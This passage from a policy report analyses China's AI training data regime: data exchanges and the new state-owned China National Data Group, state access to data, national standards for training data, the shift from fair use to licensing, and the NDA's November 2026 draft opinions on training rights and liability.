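Official exchanges' share of data transactions rose from under 5 percent in 2021 to around 20 percent in 2024. The Commission's staff take these figures from Ran Guo, a researcher affiliated with the Asia Society Policy Institute. The figures cover all data, not just AI training data, and include deals that exchanges merely registered.

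Judging by the staff's other numbers, registration seems to account for much of the increase. They cite estimates of over 200 billion yuan a year for the whole market. The exchanges in Shenzhen, Guiyang, Beijing and Shanghai together reported about 10 billion yuan of trade in 2023, or 5 percent of that. A 20 percent share by value would require about 40 billion yuan. Smaller exchanges and growth in 2024 would narrow the gap, and the share may count deals rather than yuan, but exchanges seem unlikely to have sold a fifth of China's traded data. The staff warn that the trading volumes conflict and often mix annual and cumulative totals.

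Government agencies and state-owned enterprises supplied most of the data sold on the Guiyang exchange as of 2023. Yet companies produced about 90 percent of the growth in China's data output in 2025, according to a national survey reported in Xinhua's *China establishes data-focused new central SOE to unlock data value* (2026). The exchanges therefore need private firms, which are the most reluctant to use them.

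Companies have several reasons not to trade their data. The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *China is Making Data an Asset* lists complex compliance requirements, difficulty valuing data and security concerns. The Commission's staff add that large technology companies see their data as a competitive advantage and have been wary of state-led exchanges since the crackdown on the industry that began in 2020. Li Yongzhuo, a lawyer quoted by Caixin, says companies won't openly trade their most valuable data, and the data that does circulate tends to have limited commercial value. Better certificates and standard contracts could reduce the legal risk of trading data, but not the risk of losing a competitive advantage.

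### A state company enters the market

China National Data Group, the state company inaugurated in October 2026, may get around some of this reluctance. It has promised to supply the AI industry with high-quality datasets and text collections. The official reason for creating it, 高 reported, is that data is scattered across departments and industries, hard to move between them and expensive to process, while good datasets remain scarce.

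The company has registered capital of 30 billion yuan, which its shareholders have pledged in these proportions, according to 钛媒体's *国家数据集团有限公司已完成工商登记，注册资本300亿元* (2026):

| Shareholder | Stake |
|---|---|
| State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission of the State Council | 20% |
| China Unicom, China Mobile and China Telecom | 15% each |
| State Grid and China Southern Power Grid | 12.5% each |
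| China Xiong'an Group | 10% |

China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026) notes that the company's chairman, Jian Qin, used to be general manager of China Unicom. The company's general manager is a former deputy head of the NDA, so its leaders know both the telecoms business and the agency's policy.

The telecoms and grid companies hold records of how people communicate and use electricity, which could be very useful for training. To use them, the group would need contracts with its shareholders and, for personal information, a legal basis.

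The group says it will help build the market and won't replace it, according to China National Radio. It plans to test licensing public data in Xiong'an, the new city near Beijing where it is based. Private data firms may still worry about competing with a supplier backed by the central government, and the group is too new to have a record either way.

### Who can watch?

Samantha Hoffman of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, bases her argument about social control partly on the industry dataset plan's list of sectors. She also argues that the national dataset platform is intended to combine data from across government agencies for AI training, and that exchanges let the state audit and track data flows. The Commission's staff claim more broadly that gathering, standardising and circulating data makes it easier for the state to obtain and use.

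The plan's text supports part of this. It calls for a "physically distributed, logically centralized" (物理分散、逻辑集中) national dataset management system that links catalogues and information about supply and demand. Regions and industries can open their own sections or connect existing systems. The plan also calls for data to be controllable and traceable from collection to audit.

A research institute has run a trial version of the platform under the NDA's guidance since 29 April 2026. According to Hoffman, officials use it to manage catalogues and monitor how datasets are built, suppliers use it to publish and evaluate datasets, and users search them. An official could learn, for example, that a hospital has 100,000 labelled chest scans, but the plan doesn't require the hospital to upload them. "Aggregate" therefore fairly describes the catalogue, but the plan doesn't say that the data itself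 will be aggregated. A 2015 policy on sharing data between government departments used the same phrase, which lends support to Hoffman's reading.

The list of sectors is also weaker evidence than her translation suggests. She translates 公共安全 as "public security" and connects it with the police. The term usually means public safety, which can include accidents and disasters as well as crime. The usual word for the police is 公安. Police datasets could still fall under the heading, but social credit, which is also on the list, supports her argument better.

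The documented powers to obtain data come from other texts. Hoffman writes that the Data Security Law requires organisations to provide data to the police and state security bodies "on demand". This slightly overstates the law, which limits such requests to protecting national security or investigating crime and requires strict approval procedures. Companies still have little room to refuse.

The registration guidelines also give state bodies a narrower form of access. Where other laws allow it, they may consult and copy registration files connected with a matter they are investigating. They must state their purpose and may not use the files for anything else. Registrars must keep the files for at least 20 years. A file on the scans would contain a sample and evidence of their origin, but not normally all 100,000 images.

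The rest is inference, since neither Hoffman nor the Commission's staff cite a case in which the police used the platform or an exchange to obtain a training dataset. In July 2026, the Trivium China Podcast gave a different view of the motive, describing Beijing's data strategy as much broader than security and aimed at unlocking economic value. Both readings can be right, since a catalogue that helps a developer find the scans would also show an investigator whom to ask for them.

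The Data Security Law applies to private deals as well as trades on the exchanges. But private deals leave fewer records for officials to search, which may give firms that remember the crackdown another reason to keep trading privately.

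## What may developers train on?

A registration certificate is evidence that our data firm had rights in its cleaned chest scans, but whether a developer may train on them depends on the CAC's rules for generative AI, two national standards, and the laws on copyright and personal information. The NDA proposed its own answer in draft "opinions" it published on 26 November 2026.

### Rules already in force

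The basic rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in July 2023, three months before the NDA opened. Article 7, in the English text on CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, requires providers of generative AI to use data and underlying models from legitimate sources and to respect other people's intellectual property. Providers also need consent to train on personal information, unless the law provides another basis. Article 4 adds a duty to prevent discrimination when selecting training data.

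The measures apply only to services that generate content for the public in China. A diagnostic model that only the hospital's own doctors use would probably fall outside them, though the laws on personal information, data security and copyright would still apply.

An April 2023 draft made providers responsible for the legitimacy of their training data's sources. The final measures dropped that wording (Library of Congress, 2023) and require providers to take effective steps to improve the data. The change is limited because providers must still use legitimate sources. Article 7 does not define a legitimate source or settle whether copying a book to train a model infringes its copyright.

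Two national standards, in force since 1 November 2025, set out specific checks for meeting these general duties. GB/T 45652-2025 covers pre-training and fine-tuning data. The second standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), covers generative AI services as a whole. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so neither is binding by itself. But the second standard supports the filing and testing of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and the 2023 measures require those services to undergo a security assessment. A company launching a public chatbot therefore has good reason to comply. Alibaba, Baidu and a police research institute helped draft both standards, while the NDA is not listed as a drafter of either.

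### What a developer has to check

Under the standards, a developer samples each source before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5 percent of the content includes "illegal and unhealthy" information, the developer must drop the source. It then filters the data it keeps. An assessor later inspects at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96 percent must be free of the listed risks. Software also checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must pass.

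The developer must also record where its data came from. This means keeping the address of each web page and, for a purchased dataset, a valid contract and the seller's commitments on source, quality and safety, with supporting evidence. If our data firm couldn't provide these, the developer would have to leave the scans out. Web crawlers must follow a site's machine-readable instructions not to collect its pages.

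Each source must supply at least 1 percent of the data of its type, such as Chinese text or images, so a developer can use at most 100 sources per type. This rule is hard to apply to large web crawls, because they cover far more than 100 domains and the companion standard lists a single domain as an example of a source. Assessors presumably count a whole crawl as one source or ignore the rule. A developer that uses foreign data must also include a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data, but the standards give no ratio.

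The developer must appoint someone to manage copyright risk, open a channel for complaints and exclude any data it finds to be infringing. The State Administration for Market Regulation standard forbids infringement, so the developer needs permission only where copyright law requires it. CSET's introduction to the standard describes a stricter rule, with procedures to keep copyrighted works out unless the developer has explicit permission.

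The scans contain health information, which is sensitive, so the developer needs each patient's separate consent or another legal basis. Developers must also have a procedure for deleting a person's information from the training data on request. The standard has no equivalent rule for models already trained on that information, so a patient who objects after training may get the scan deleted without any change to the model.

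CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Enforcement is also doubtful because developers can use the standard to assess themselves, and many of the tests consist of reading the company's own records.

### Viewpoint, bias and sensitive data

The "illegal and unhealthy" category covers 29 types of risk, some of them political. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), a translation of an earlier draft of the training data standard, notes that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering content about China.

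The testing documents for high-quality datasets similarly ban content that "violates socialist core values", in Hoffman's translation, or that is discriminatory, commercially unlawful or harmful to others' rights. The core values are an official list of twelve, from prosperity and democracy to patriotism and friendship, which gives dataset builders little idea of what content is banned. A "correct" viewpoint is also one of five dimensions of dataset quality, alongside scale, security, results and breadth of application. A collection on modern Chinese history could therefore fail the test even if it were accurate and useful to a model.

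The 5 percent rule can exclude harmless material. Suppose a developer samples 1,000 articles from an overseas news site and 60 fall into the banned categories. That is 6 percent, so the developer cannot use any of the site, including its football reports and recipes. The viewpoint rule would hardly affect chest scans, but it could remove a good deal of news, history and political writing.

A blanket ban on discriminatory content would also create a problem for developers whose models have to recognise abuse, since those models need examples of it. The companion standard partly addresses this by providing for special data that teaches models to respond safely, which it recommends storing separately.

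Item 16 of the industry dataset plan covers ethics more broadly. It calls for research into ethical norms, prohibits the illegal collection or use of sensitive data, and directs dataset builders to guard against bias. The clause on sensitive data adds little, because it bans only what is already illegal. The bias clause could matter more. If 90 percent of the hospital's scans came from men, the model might miss disease in women, and the remedy would be to add scans of women rather than exclude data. But the plan sets no test for bias and does not require builders to publish the make-up of their datasets.

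Hoffman sees political control in the official definition of quality. The wording supports her, but she cites no test of how it affects a model. Chinese chatbots refuse many political questions, but this is weak evidence about their training data because the companion standard also regulates their answers. It requires at least 90 percent of sampled outputs to be free of the listed risks and models to refuse obviously extreme questions. A researcher would have to train the same model with and without the excluded material to isolate the effect of the data rules.

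### From fair use to licences

The industry dataset plan's copyright provisions changed more than any other part between the draft and the final text. Item 15 of the April 2026 draft proposed to "appropriately expand the boundaries of fair use under copyright", in CSET's translation. Fair use is use that the law allows without the copyright owner's permission, such as quoting a passage in a review. The draft also proposed exploring a flexible regulatory system for the training stage.

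Both proposals are missing from the June text, which Yicai published in full. The NDA now promises to improve the rules on using data for training, promote the "orderly" use of copyrighted works, and improve the mechanisms for authorising the use of data and sharing the income. In a new sentence, the NDA also calls for research into synthetic data.

Suppose a developer wants to train its medical model on a publisher's textbooks. With a wide enough fair use exception, it could buy one copy of each book, scan them and train on the scans. The publisher would be paid for those copies and could not refuse the training, though it might still sue if the model reproduced whole chapters. The April draft did not specify how much the fair use exception would change, so nobody could tell whether it would cover commercial training.

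Under the approach in the June text, the developer would ask for permission and pay, perhaps a fixed fee or a share of the model's income. The publisher could bargain or, if licensing is voluntary, refuse. A developer that wants 10,000 textbooks would have to negotiate a great many licences, some of them for illustrations that the publisher doesn't own. Large AI companies can afford this more easily than small ones. A collective licence covering many publishers would reduce the work, but the plan does not propose one, set a rate or explain how authors and publishers would divide the money.

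Neither text changed copyright law, which the NDA has no power to amend, so the draft did not protect a developer that copied unlicensed textbooks in May.

Trivium China's *NDA’s sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026) took the plan's final version as a sign that the authorities were struggling with intellectual property in AI data. MLex's *China to refine data rules for AI model training under new plan* (2026), published the same day, stressed the promise of further rules. Trivium's description of the plan as "less ambitious" is fair on copyright, since the NDA dropped the only specific legal change it had proposed and retained the promise to work on the subject.

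Some Chinese researchers want to go further than the April draft did. Lin (2025), in *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究*, argued that China has too little training data, that the data is poor in quality and scattered, and that regulation is one of the causes. Lin proposed an exemption from intellectual property rules, and regulation that is lenient about what enters a model and strict about what comes out (宽进严出). This would help developers that cannot trace every owner, but it would leave publishers to prove harm from a model's answers, which is difficult if the model has absorbed a textbook's explanations without repeating its sentences.

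### The November draft

On 4 June 2026, the day after the date on the final plan, Liu Liehong chaired a symposium on improving data rules to support AI. DeepSeek, ByteDance, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent sent representatives, and experts came from Higher Education Press, Capital Medical University and several other institutions. Securities Times reported general agreement that the rules needed more work, but did not report what the AI companies or the publisher asked for. The draft opinions that followed in November have almost the same title as the symposium, so the symposium was probably an early step in writing them.

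The draft contains twelve measures in three groups, as 高 reported. Comments close on 6 December 2026, ten days after publication. Jiemian News published the full text.

The first measure applies three-rights separation to AI. Whoever has the right to use data may use it for training and for inference, which is running a trained model to answer requests. Whoever has the right to operate data may supply it to others for the same purposes. Both permissions depend on obeying the law, keeping to the contract and respecting other people's lawful rights, conditions that recur throughout the draft. The draft leaves open the hardest question, which is whether training on an unlicensed textbook infringes the publisher's copyright. If it does, the permission doesn't apply.

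The second measure lets companies train on data they collect in their own operations, under the same conditions. It also covers data from smart devices and cloud services. If a factory rents machines whose manufacturer collects vibration readings, the factory could obtain a copy and train on it or pass it to an AI developer. The manufacturer could train on the readings or pass them on only with the factory's explicit authorisation. The measure gives companies the right to obtain a copy but does not mention individuals, so it would not help a patient who wants a copy of a scan.

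The third measure covers "derived data". A company with the right to use some data may process it until its content, form or structure changes substantially and its value rises significantly, then train on the result or supply it to others. This could be very useful to our data firm, which might have a right to use the scans but no right to license them. Adding a radiologist's reasoning to every image might be enough, though converting the files to another format presumably would not. The draft leaves the exact threshold to future guidance and doesn't specify whether synthetic data counts.

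### When the contract is silent

The fourth measure encourages companies to register their data, buy registered data and use model contracts that spell out permitted purposes. If a contract does not specify what the data is for, the measure lets the buyer use it for AI training or supply it to others for training, as long as the buyer follows the law and respects others' rights. This may be the most important provision in the draft for data sellers.

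Under the fifth measure, by contrast, a contractor gets no rights by default in the client's data or the results, and needs the client's explicit authorisation to train on either. This is in line with the registration guidelines' rule on commissioned work.

If the contract doesn't mention AI, our data firm may not train on scans that the hospital hires it to clean, but it may train on a copy that the hospital sells it and pass that copy to a developer, provided that patients' rights allow it. Hospitals would therefore need to check every sales contract for a purpose clause. The draft doesn't specify whether the rule would cover contracts that companies signed before they were considering AI training. It also doesn't explain how a buyer could supply data to others without the right to operate it, which the first measure seems to require.

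### Payment without a price

The sixth measure supports AI companies in setting up data departments and exchanging money, other data or models for good data. It also suggests that AI companies offer creators free, high-quality creative tools and explore ways of sharing benefits over the longer term. An illustrator might get a free image generator in return for work that helped to train it, which is a poor bargain if the illustrator's customers switch to the generator.

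The draft creates no right to payment and no formula for calculating payment. If another law has special rules for a type of data, that law prevails, so a publisher could still demand a licence fee under copyright law.

### Keeping the model after a mistake

The seventh measure requires AI companies to take "reasonable and necessary" steps to prevent their models from producing unlawful content, output that breaches privacy, trade secrets or copyright, and output that conflicts with mainstream values. They also need a complaints channel and an emergency procedure. A company that has followed the law and taken such steps could cite them to reduce or avoid liability, as Yicai also reported. The measure is close to the strict half of Lin's proposal but gives careful companies a defence. The draft does not define reasonable steps, so a developer could not know in advance whether blocking long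 quotations from textbooks would be enough.

The ninth measure would extend similar protection to buyers of data. It proposes exploring the use of a registration certificate as an important factor in deciding whether a buyer took reasonable care. If our data firm had a certificate but had forged the patients' consent forms, a developer sued by a patient could cite the certificate as evidence that it had taken reasonable care. That would make registration more valuable and the registrar's review more important.

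Under the same measure, if a problem with the data comes to light after a model is built, the developer may still enjoy "relevant rights and interests" in the model once it has accepted its legal responsibility, as long as this does not break the law. One argument for the rule is that a large model may draw on thousands of datasets, and scrapping it because of one bad purchase would be very expensive.

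The rule could give developers less reason to get permission. Suppose a licence costs 5 million yuan, compensation for training without one is also 5 million, and the chance of discovery is one in two. Skipping the licence would then cost the developer 2.5 million yuan on average. If the developer also stood to lose a model worth 50 million, the average cost would be 27.5 million, and the licence would be much cheaper. The rule covers problems discovered "afterwards", which might exclude a developer that knew about them from the start, but the draft is not explicit about this.

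The remaining measures are less contentious. The eighth calls for quality tests suited to each industry and use. The tenth promotes mediation and arbitration and encourages companies to keep records of data sources and permissions, as providers of public services are already expected to do under the training data standard. The eleventh encourages companies to use AI to reconcile inconsistent data. The twelfth repeats the duty to follow the data security and personal information laws, and warns against poisoned or fabricated data, unauthorised caching and illegal transfers abroad.

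### What legal force would it have?

The final text would be policy guidance without the force of a statute, so it could not override copyright or personal information law. The draft sets no penalties. A court could treat a registration certificate as evidence of care, but the opinions would not require it to. The promise that a developer may keep its model is also weak, because the guidance could not stop a judge or regulator with a legal basis from ordering the model's removal.

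The draft makes the NDA and the NDRC responsible for implementation. It assigns no task to the CAC, the National Copyright Administration or the courts, although the liability rules would need their cooperation. The final version would be considerably stronger if those bodies signed it. In the meantime, local governments, especially in the data pilot zones, are to try out their own measures.

The opinions could still influence private contracts, because companies often follow official guidance when writing them. A hospital selling scans now would be wise to state in the contract whether the buyer may train on them. The wording may change before the NDA issues the opinions, as the fair use proposal's did between April and June.
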